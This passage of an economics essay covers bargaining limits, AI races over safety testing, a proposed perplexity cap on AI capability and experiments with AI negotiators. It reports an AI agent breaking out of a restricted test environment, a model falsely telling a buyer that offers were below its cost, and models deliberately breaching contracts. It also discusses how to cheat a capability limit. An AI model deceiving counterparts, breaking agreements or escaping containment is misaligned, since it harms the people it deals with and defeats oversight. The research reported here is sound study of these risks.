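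The 84% limit also applies to an AI agent that exchanges a million offers a second, because the agent is still following some procedure. Loyalty to its owner doesn't remove the limit either, because a loyal agent bids less than the item is worth to its owner for the same reason the owner would. An agent that always told the truth would usually get its owner a worse price.

AI could still help people get closer to the limit. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) recounts that the game of naming prices has many possible equilibria, with gains ranging from zero to the 84%. Bargainers who expect each other to be stubborn can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, but well-designed agents might settle on a good one. *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found significantly more inefficiency when human bargainers had private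 information than when they knew each other's figures.

The loss depends on the range of possible figures, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best voluntary, unsubsidised procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, though in some cases hardly more. The strong claim fails because even a perfect negotiator fails to capture some of the gains. The moderate claim does better, because getting half or more of the gain from a deal that never happened before is a considerable improvement.

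That guarantee assumes that the procedure's designer wants to help the traders, but a platform that controls the only channel between them might maximise its own profit instead. In the standard example, a broker doing this arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $1/2$. This captures half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of those. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) shows that for other ranges of values, the captured share can fall almost to zero. Cheap AI agents would therefore do less good if one company supplied them all.

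The number of people also matters. In a market with many buyers and sellers of the same thing, the loss per person shrinks towards zero, because nobody can move the price much by exaggerating. Clean air on a street is different, because either all the residents get it or none do. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if everyone affected by a project has to consent to it, the chance of agreement can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile. Each person can reasonably hope to get more by holding out. This is a serious problem for Krier's bargaining clubs and suggests that large groups need majority votes or other rules that can override a few objectors. Some of those objectors will then lose, so the result is not a Pareto improvement.

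*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes companies that would each gain by breaking any agreement, however easily they reached it. The paper notes that Coase himself doubted that private bargaining would work among many parties.

### Proof, ignorance and forgetting

AI might change some of the conditions the theorem depends on, most obviously that each side keeps its figure secret. If both sides could see both figures, they could trade whenever the buyer's was higher and split the difference.

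People might volunteer the information if they could prove it. A family that hardly minds the fumes would want to prove this so the workshop can't charge it much for the filter. Once such families have disclosed, the workshop will assume that a silent family minds more. The family with the next-lowest figure then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until nearly everyone has. Families that value their privacy would also feel this pressure.

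Verifiable disclosure should help most when costs show up in accounts or measurements, and least when they are feelings, which are hard to check. The workshop can show a supplier's quotation for the filter, but the family has no document that proves how much it dislikes the smell. An AI agent could estimate that from the family's behaviour, such as how often it closes the windows, but a family that knew about the estimate might close them more often.

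Even when a claim can be proved, the proof may reveal more than people want. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out a British government research programme, describes agents that could prove a single fact about someone's health record without handing over the record. It acknowledges that the necessary cryptography is not yet practical for many uses, and that secure hardware is practical but gives weaker protection. ARIA has put nearly £50 million into the programme.

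Agents could also forget what they see. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) begins with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and lets other people know it has done so. Such a pill would solve a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Nobody wants to buy a secret without inspecting it, but a buyer who has inspected it no longer needs to pay. People can't forget on command, but a buyer could send an AI agent to read an invention inside a sealed part of a computer chip. If the agent declined to buy, the system would erase everything except its answer.

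This would need hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running and hide its contents from the machine's owner. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The buyer must also have no hidden copy. Even a plain "no" gives the buyer some information, so a buyer who could send the same agent a hundred times with different offers would soon learn the seller's lowest price. Schlegel and Sun therefore discuss programs that can run only once.

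Forgetting doesn't by itself get around the theorem. If the family's agent tells the workshop's agent how much the family minds the fumes, the workshop's agent can use that figure to set the price before forgetting it. Unless the agents can check the figures and have committed to a fair pricing rule, each side still has a reason to exaggerate. Forgetting helps indirectly, because a company that would never let a rival keep its accounts might let the rival's agent check them and then forget them.

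Forgetting also doesn't necessarily benefit both sides. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a pharmacy sells a pill to the same customer on two days, and the customer values each pill at the same amount, between $0 and $100. If the pharmacy remembers, it charges $30 on the first day and $60 on the second to anyone who bought. Some customers anticipate this and refuse to buy on the first day. If the pharmacy can commit to forgetting, it charges $50 both days, and its expected revenue rises from $45 to $50. But the customer's expected gain, calculated from the same figures, falls from $32.50 to $25, so the customer loses more than the pharmacy gains.

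Traders can also get around the theorem by knowing less about their own values and costs. Schottmüller supposes that the buyer learns only whether their value is above $1/3$, that the seller learns only whether their cost is below $2/3$, and that they trade at a price of $1/2$ if both conditions hold. Neither can profit by lying, and they capture more of the possible gains than fully informed traders do. They capture even more with finer categories.

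| What the traders know, and who arranges the trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Each knows only their own figure; a profit-seeking broker | 50% |
| Each knows only their own figure; the best voluntary procedure | 84% |
| Each knows only whether their own figure passes one threshold | 89% |
| Each knows roughly where their own figure lies, in the best categories found | 97.5% |
| Both know both figures | 100% |

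Some of these trades turn out badly. A buyer with a value of 0.4 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 would both say yes, and each would lose 0.1. Traders would therefore want to check their exact figures before answering. A company might be able to avoid seeing its figure by having a sealed AI system do the valuation and report only the category, but a family usually already knows how much fumes bother it.

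Initial ownership can matter too. According to Schottmüller, earlier research found that the loss can disappear if both parties begin as part-owners. A partner who may end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate the object's value. This works better for a jointly owned business than for a polluted street, but it shows that initial rights can affect how much two people gain together as well as who pays.

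Researchers have begun to test such ideas on AI agents. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) covers bargaining between AI buyers and sellers with varying amounts of information about each other, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) covers agents that write their own agreements.

### Promises that a ruler can break

All these remedies assume someone can enforce a deal. The *political Coase theorem* extends Coase's argument to governments, holding that rulers and citizens would bargain their way to whatever policies made the country richest. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that the theorem fails because people with power can't credibly promise not to use it later.

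Suppose a ruler takes $1 billion a year from a state monopoly that costs the citizens $5 billion. The citizens could offer the ruler $2 billion a year to abolish it, and both sides would gain. But a ruler who keeps the army can take the $2 billion and then seize the businesses that replace the monopoly. If the ruler gives up the army first, the citizens can stop paying. No court above the ruler can enforce the deal, so it may fail even if both sides know all the facts and negotiation takes no time, effort or money.

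Krier calls this a tricky challenge and offers two replies. Agents would record prices and payments publicly, making theft and bribery easier to see and so politically riskier. Governments could also automate audits, public spending oversight and dispute resolution, making it harder to abuse power unnoticed.

Both would help in countries where rulers fear voters, judges or their own officials, but would do much less against a ruler who doesn't care who is watching. A ruler who controls the computers can switch off the auditor, and one with automated police would need fewer people who might refuse an order. Rulers have sometimes bound themselves, but usually by giving real power to somebody else. After 1688, for example, English monarchs depended on Parliament for money, and many historians think this is why lenders came to trust the government's promises. AI might help design or monitor such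 an arrangement, but the ruler would still have to give up some power, which many are unwilling to do.

### Frictions worth keeping

One reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful, because people who overcome them show what they really want or can do. Job applications are again an example. Suppose an application takes an hour of the applicant's time, worth $20. Someone who values the chance of the job at $100 applies, and someone who values it at $5 doesn't, so employers hear mainly from keen applicants. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, both apply and their letters look equally enthusiastic.

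Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some friction, perhaps by charging for each post or listing. A $20 charge for a job application would discourage casual applicants about as well as the lost hour did. Unlike the hour, which benefited nobody, the $20 goes to someone and could pay for a careful reading of the application. But $20 matters much more to an unemployed person than to a well-paid one, so the charge would also deter some poor applicants who badly want the job. An employer could reduce that problem by refunding everyone who turns up for an interview, though applicants would still have to find the money first.

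## Whether abundance or enforcement can end harmful competition

Easier negotiation does little for rivals who would each gain by breaking their agreement. Imagine two companies about to release similar AI systems into a market worth $10 billion. Safety testing costs a company $1 billion and takes several months. If both test, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one skips testing, it releases first and takes $8 billion of the market. Each untested release also costs both companies an expected $2 billion, because accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry. The table gives the profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

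| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4 and 4 | −1 and 6 |
| A skips testing | 6 and −1 | 1 and 1 |

If B tests, A earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. If B skips, A earns 1 by skipping and loses 1 by testing. A therefore skips testing no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 1 when both could have earned 4 by testing, and the public gets two untested products. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

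AI could end this race only if it removed the delay that testing causes. If testing were free but no faster, both companies would earn 5 by testing, and either could still earn 6 by skipping it alone. If testing were also instant, skipping it would no longer give anyone a head start, so neither company would have a reason to skip. A larger market makes the problem worse. With $100 billion at stake, a company would gain 29 by skipping alone, up from 2.

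*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) makes a general version of this argument. It describes "multipolar traps", in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Anyone who refuses falls behind, so eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. One example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. Each farm earns $700 a month if they all use filters and nothing if none do. But a farmer who switches off his own filter saves $300 and loses only $1.

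Alexander says surplus resources can hold such traps back, but he expects the relief to be temporary. For example, when a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals there have more food than they can eat until they multiply. He also doubts that a strict government could protect its people from the traps for long, because less scrupulous societies abroad would outcompete it. He hopes for a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop the competition everywhere.

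A reply on the blog Nintil, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds this too pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. To check this, suppose company A counts every dollar that others lose as five cents of its own. It still skips testing, because it gains $2 billion and counts B's $5 billion loss as only $0.25 billion. But A would test if an untested release also did more than $35 billion of harm to the public. A little concern for others can therefore matter a lot when there are many victims. Alexander's worry still applies, though, because investors may prefer to fund a company that lacks this concern.

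### Whether plenty makes rivals peaceful

The engineer K. Eric Drexler is more optimistic about abundance. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that the prospect of enormous growth could make rivals less greedy, even if dividing the resources remains zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses. He measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

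Let two countries each hold half of a total of 1, and let AI make the total 1,000 times larger. An equal share grows from 0.5 to 500, while a country that seized 90% would have 900. The value of the growth and the further value of the seizure are

$$\ln \frac{500}{0.5} \approx 6.9 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln \frac{900}{500} \approx 0.6$$

If the total grew by only 50%, the growth would be worth 0.4, less than the seizure. Drexler concludes that when growth is large enough, getting a substantial share of it matters more to each side than getting the larger share.

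That comparison is correct, but a country deciding whether to fight needs a different one. It has to compare a sure half with a gamble on winning 90% or being left with 10%. If $p$ is its chance of success, the attempt pays only if

$$p \ln 0.9 + (1-p) \ln 0.1 > \ln 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 9} \approx 0.73$$

Making the total 1,000 times larger adds $\ln 1000$ to both sides of the inequality and leaves the threshold of 0.73 unchanged. On these assumptions, a country that would fight in a poor world would also fight in a rich one. The threshold is above one half only because the logarithmic scale gives losses more weight than equal gains, whatever the size of the total.

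The result changes if fighting puts the growth at risk. If the loser gets none of the growth and keeps only its original 0.5, the attempt pays only if

$$p > \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1800} \approx 0.92$$

A war might also destroy the growth for both sides. Even a country certain to win 90% should keep the peace if the chance of destroying the growth exceeds $\ln 1.8 / \ln 1000$, or about 8.5%.

| How much the total grows | Chance of success needed if the loser gets 10% of the new total | Chance needed if the loser keeps only its original holding | Largest risk of destroying the growth worth taking for a certain win |
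|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.73 | 0.41 | Any |
| 10 times | 0.73 | 0.80 | 26% |
| 1,000 times | 0.73 | 0.92 | 8.5% |
| 1 million times | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% |

Drexler includes the danger of conflict and mentions global destruction as a possible loss. The calculation suggests that his argument depends on this danger if value is logarithmic, because without it the growth makes no difference to the decision.

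Drexler's other supporting argument is that people may want extra wealth less than the logarithmic scale implies. In a footnote, he compares someone with $100,000 a year who could double it with someone who is about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. The two doublings are equal on the scale, but most people would try much harder for the first. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which people view it.

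One can represent wants that people can nearly satisfy by giving a holding $Q$ the value

$$\frac{Q}{Q + 0.5}$$

which never exceeds 1. Before the growth, moving from a half share to 90% raises this value from 0.50 to 0.64. After 1,000-fold growth, it raises it from 0.9990 to 0.9994. A war that cost a country even a thousandth of full satisfaction would then not be worth winning.

Drexler's argument works if conflict endangers the growth or if people's wants have a limit. I think both conditions often hold for ordinary citizens, who mostly want comfort and safety, but rulers may be different. Drexler accepts that a desire for power over other people remains a problem, and anyone who cares mainly about rank (a positional good) will still want the 90%.

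The argument also works only if leaders see the growth coming and treat it as one large step. At 3.5% a year, roughly the historical rate Drexler cites for the world economy, 1,000-fold growth takes about 200 years. At the 30% a year that McCluskey forecast, it takes 26 years. At that rate, a leader who looks four years ahead expects the economy to almost triple. Over those four years, seizing 90% is worth more than half as much as the growth. The footnote acknowledges that a series of incremental decisions is not the same as a single transformative one.

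A country that would not attack for gain might still attack out of fear. If whichever country strikes first wins 70% of the time, neither would attack a rival it trusted, because that is below the 73% chance of winning needed to make an attack worthwhile. But if a country thought there was more than a 7.5% chance that its rival was about to attack, it would do better to strike first. When the loser forfeits 1,000-fold growth, that threshold rises to about 36%, so countries with more to lose from war can tolerate more suspicion. Drexler maintains that defences could keep each side safe even if the other were much richer, but he leaves the argument for this to other work.

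Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, also rely on defence in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*. They fear two opposite outcomes, one in which a single person, group or AI dominates everyone else, and one in which competition gradually eliminates whatever does not help people compete. To avoid both, they propose a coalition of people and AI systems that makes mutually beneficial deals and spends part of the gains on protecting itself. An ambitious AI might then find it easier to develop unclaimed resources in space than to fight over the Earth.

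They guess that defence has enough of an advantage for this to work, but call it an empirical question. They write that if attack is easier, there may not be much anyone can do. Unclaimed resources would also run out eventually if Schwitzgebel is right about lineages that keep copying themselves.

One defense of the unequal results uses an example in which Alice has 2 units, Bob has 1, and both holdings double every year. Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This would comfort Bob if he wanted things that machines can make, such as medicines. But if he and Alice were bidding for the same plot of land, she could still outbid him two to one every year.

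### Companies that automate too much

Rivals can also reduce their shared wealth without attacking one another. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models companies that each choose what share of their jobs to give to AI. A company that automates saves on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less, which lowers sales for every company in the industry.

In the paper's illustrative figures, converted to dollars, a worker earns $100 and AI does the same job for $30, saving the employer $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the income that laid-off workers lose. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales, because the worker would have spent half of the missing $70 in income on its products. In an industry of ten equal companies, the one that lays off the worker loses only $3.50 of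 those sales.

Some jobs are harder to automate than others. To complete the example, let the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rise steadily from zero for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. A company stops automating when this cost has used up the saving that remains after its own lost sales. With $N$ companies, the share of jobs it automates is

$$\frac{70 - 35/N}{100}$$

while the share that would bring the companies the most profit together is

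$$\frac{70 - 35}{100} = 35\%$$

The table shows what follows, with profit measured against the case in which nobody automates.

| Number of companies | Share of jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 | $53.45 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

When there are very many companies, automation cuts workers' income by almost half and adds nothing to profit. A monopolist avoids this because it bears the whole loss of sales, just as a single owner of all the fish farms would keep the filters on.

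Talking does not help the companies in this model, even if they can talk freely. Each company's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so any company that promised to stop automating at 35% would gain by going further. A contract that a court enforced against all ten would work, but each company would prefer to stay out and let the other nine restrain themselves. In an extension of the model, better AI makes the excess automation worse because each company automates more in the hope of taking sales from rivals, but the expected gains cancel out when they all do it.

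The paper favours taxing each job a company automates by the amount that automating it costs other companies. With ten companies, the tax would be $31.50, and each company would choose to stop automating at 35% of its jobs. The revenue could pay for retraining. If retraining raised the share of lost income that workers recover from 30% to 60%, each layoff would cost the industry only $20 in sales, and the tax could fall to $18. A universal basic income would protect people from poverty, and a tax on capital income could raise money, but in the model neither changes what a company gains by automating one more job.

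The model shows clearly how a race can persist despite free bargaining, but it is weaker evidence that companies are automating too much today. The paper cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Such layoffs fit the model, but they would also occur if automation did society more good than harm. The model's measure of losses counts profits and wages but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic version, owners also spend nothing on the industry's products, though Falk and Tsoukalas report that companies still automate too much when owners do.

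A government would also struggle to set the right tax. It would have to know how much laid-off workers cut their spending and which companies lose those sales, and a tax set too high would discourage useful automation. If only one country had the tax, its companies might lose sales to untaxed companies abroad. Governments could then end up competing with each other to keep taxes low.

### Someone to enforce the rules

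A penalty would also work on the two AI companies. If an enforcer fined them more than $2 billion for each untested release, each company would earn more by testing, whatever the other did. Both would then test, so the enforcer would never have to collect the fine. It would only need to be able to detect untested releases and be strong enough to make a company pay. A government can usually do this to companies in its own country, but no one can reliably do it to powerful states.

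A central power able to end harmful competition would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a risk separate from takeover by AI itself. A central power would need to have good intentions and keep them, because nobody could replace it. If there were a 1% chance each year that a tyrant permanently captured it, the chance over 50 years would be about 39%. But if unrestrained competition had a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance over 50 years would also be about 39%.

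To keep power from concentrating, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. But the more parties can build advanced AI, the more of them have to take part in any agreement to slow down, so protecting against a tyrant makes it harder to protect against a race. A more intelligent enforcer does not remove this trade-off, because it is better at stopping violations but also harder to resist.

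The Gardener removes the trade-off only if people can be sure, before they give it power, that it shares human values. If they are wrong, they can't take the power back. They would also have to agree on whose values it should follow, and patients disagreed even over the narrow question of drug approval.

Enforcement need not be so complete. Governments phased out CFCs without a world government, partly by restricting CFC trade with countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. A body with the power to inspect AI companies, but no army and no AI of its own, would be less dangerous than a Gardener but also less able to stop a determined state.

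*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements, such as those to share power, are feasible only before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. This is probably because countries have more reason to limit the leader when they don't know who it will be. Once one country is clearly ahead, such an agreement would require it to give up an advantage it already has.

### A proposed limit on AI capability

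In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

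On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says that after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, it temporarily stopped developing and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost".

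Its chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure the limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each piece of text that actually came next, then over $n$ pieces

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \quad L = -\frac{1}{n}(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n)$$

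A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar companies from going below a certain score. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, though he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Publishing scores does not change what a company gains by racing, but it could help rivals notice who is doing it. This matters when the same companies meet repeatedly. Let the two companies in the first table each test for as long as the other does. By skipping, a company gains an extra 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round, because both earn 1 where they would have earned 4. If it values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, it keeps testing when

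$$2 < 3(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta > 0.4$$

Most companies probably value next year's payoff at well over 40% of this year's. But $\delta$ also includes the chance that there will be another round. If a company thought that breaking the limit once had a better than 60% chance of giving it a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would no longer restrain it. AI that speeds up its own development makes such a lead more plausible, so companies may be least likely to keep their promises at that stage, which is also when the promises matter most.

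Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

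OpenAI's models show how large this gap can be. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have barely slowed OpenAI during those years. It would do more now, because pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3.

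In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the effect of a cap by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a considerable delay, and it might be very valuable because the purpose of a cap is to gain time for safety research. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold, especially if companies that faced a cap put all their effort into other methods.

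Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would be good but incomplete. A company could cheat by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its perplexity on that text infinite, but it would be almost as useful. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Companies would also keep discovering better methods that the limit kept them from using, and capability could jump if a company later broke the rule or a thief stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

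The proposal does not yet solve the enforcement problem. Constantin points out that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, praises competition because it helps prevent a concentration of power. A strong enforcer would need to restrain that competition without acquiring too much power itself. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, with auditors who can read each company's training methods and data. These auditors would know the industry's most valuable secrets, so the companies would have to trust them not to pass them to a rival or a government.

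## Experiments with AI negotiators and mediators

Researchers have begun to use small games to test how well AI agents find good deals, whether they keep them, and how much an enforcer helps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, uses a game called CT-Bench. Two AI agents start in one corner of a 16-square board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player has 14 red chips, the other has 14 blue ones, and each has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Each agent is instructed to care only about its own score.

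On 20 of the 80 boards both players can finish alone, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only the red player can. In the main version, the agents can't hand over chips. They can only promise to pay when the other player steps on a certain colour, and can then refuse. A player who no longer needs help saves 5 points by refusing.

Before the first move, the agents can exchange up to eight messages to agree on a contract. A tile contract lists specific squares and who will pay for them. Software then moves the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero. Under a points contract, a player who finishes must give the other up to 20 points. With a plain-language contract, a separate AI model rereads the negotiation at every move and judges whether the agreement covers that move. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves, mostly once per board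 for each type of contract. The table gives averages across the models.

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finish | Games in which both beat their score from playing alone (boards where only red can finish alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Tile | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Plain-language | 75% | 57% | 9% |

The tile contract added about 17 points to an average game, apparently because it made promises reliable. In another version of the game, where agents swap chips on the spot and need less trust, the contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. One small model, Qwen-3-30B, broke 94% of its promises without a contract. Against it, on boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 averaged less than 4 points without a contract and about 50 with a tile contract.

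On boards where neither player could finish alone, plain-language contracts reduced the share of games in which both finished from 61% without a contract to 46%. The agreements covered about as many squares as the tile contracts did, which was slightly too few, but the agents often refused the extra trades they needed, saying they already had a contract.

Contracts seldom produced a Pareto improvement on the boards where one player was stronger, as the last column shows, though deals that benefited both players were possible. Suppose red can finish alone in six moves and score 70, while blue is one red chip short and will score nothing. If red supplies that chip, red drops to 65 and blue gets 75. Blue can then give red 18 points, leaving red with 83 and blue with 57. In one game, a GPT-4.1 agent playing red asked for 20 points in return for such help and settled for 18. Tile contracts raised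 the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, and outside a game, a party that gains nothing has little reason to sign.

Enforcement in CT-Bench is also free. If a court charged the players more than a combined 17 points per game, they would do better on average without the contract.

### When agents know each other's figures

GPT-4.1 agents in the stronger position negotiated much better terms in CT-Bench when they could see how badly the other player needed help. Under points contracts, their net gain was 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't see this. So information affects both whether parties find a gain and how they divide it. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, private information causes lost deals, which suggests that agents who knew everything would lose none.

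*Who Should Know What?*, from November 2026, tested how ten models trade with different information, mostly against copies of themselves. In its auctions, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. Software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Across 30 such markets, Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, and 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures than with rankings.

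The agents had become greedier. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. A seller who knows the buyer's value may ask for $70, and a buyer who knows the seller's cost may offer $50. Both know that a deal is possible, but neither can revise a price, so they lose the $40 gain from trade. They could avoid this by both naming $60, which splits the gain equally, but many other splits are possible and the rules don't require this one.

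Talking gives them a chance to recover. When one buyer and one seller could exchange six messages, giving Grok 4.7 exact figures raised its rate of agreement from 80% to 100% over 30 negotiations. Each completed deal produces the same total gain however the two sides divide it, so disclosure eliminated the waste here. But the deals became very unequal. The average agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.17 on a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19, and most of the gain went to whoever made the first offer. GPT-6 Sol's results became more equal with the same information, so the effect on equality depends on the model.

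Exact figures helped more when good deals were hard to find. With two goods to swap, exact figures lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98% to 91% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten goods, which allow far more possible swaps, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures.

The researchers also gave the figures to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the total gain. It proposed a swap, which took place only if both sides accepted. With exact figures, the mediators came close to the maximum for all four models tested this way. Agents who negotiated directly, by contrast, did better with less information. The mediators' results are encouraging for proposals to let a sealed AI system see both sides' secrets, but the researchers supplied the true figures, and owners reporting their own would have the usual reason to exaggerate.

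One negotiation shows how exaggeration can ruin a deal. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time the seller replied that the price was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes on the second offer. It rejected the last offer, and both got nothing. A single example can't show how common such false claims are. People make them too, and a loyal agent may sometimes gain by bluffing.

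Other mistakes helped nobody. In 13 of 270 negotiations, Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price, such as paying 55 for an item it valued at 41.4, and the software blocked the trade. In 11 of those cases, the model wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. The models ran with low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have prevented many of these errors.

### Whether agents keep their word

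An agreement is of little use if one side can abandon it halfway through. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests agents on contracts that nobody enforces. In the main scenario, a customer and a caterer write a contract in ordinary English, then alternate payments and deliveries for eleven weeks. Ingredient prices may change, food may spoil, and some orders arrive incomplete.

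Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with one another and with copies of themselves 162 times and reached 159 agreements. In 15% of these, at least one side could expect to end up worse off than with no deal. Most of the bad deals came from the settings with the most uncertainty. In one of these settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that on average benefited both sides. The agents rarely included terms covering a delivery that fell short unless the prompt suggested such terms.

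A simple program that opens with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches could find better contracts than the pairs did. The comparison favors the program because it uses the best results from many versions but each pair's average over three attempts. Still, it shows that negotiators could reach good contracts while keeping their figures secret.

To study contract performance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts, told them only to maximise their own payoff, and ran 4,860 games against simple programs. As the customer of a caterer that kept its side of the contract, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It finished with $366 in money and food on average, compared with $344 for a program that paid as agreed. Models playing the caterer broke the contract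 first in 16% to 42% of games, depending on the model. Easier contracts did not make the agents more reliable. Based on the agents' written reasoning, the researchers classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

The game ends with the last payment, so a customer that wants only money has no reason to make that payment. Requiring full payment before the last delivery would instead give the caterer a reason to withhold the food. The same kind of incentive leads two AI companies to skip safety tests.

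Prompts that forbade agents to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with each other again, cut such breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. Agents earned less with these prompts, and the caterers earned much less than an honest program did. An owner who wants the most money from a single deal therefore has a reason to leave these instructions out.

### Studies with people

People don't bargain perfectly either. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paid 216 Americans to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had secret values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. The groups played 144 games, and AI agents then played from the same starting positions. In the games with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o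 captured 62%.

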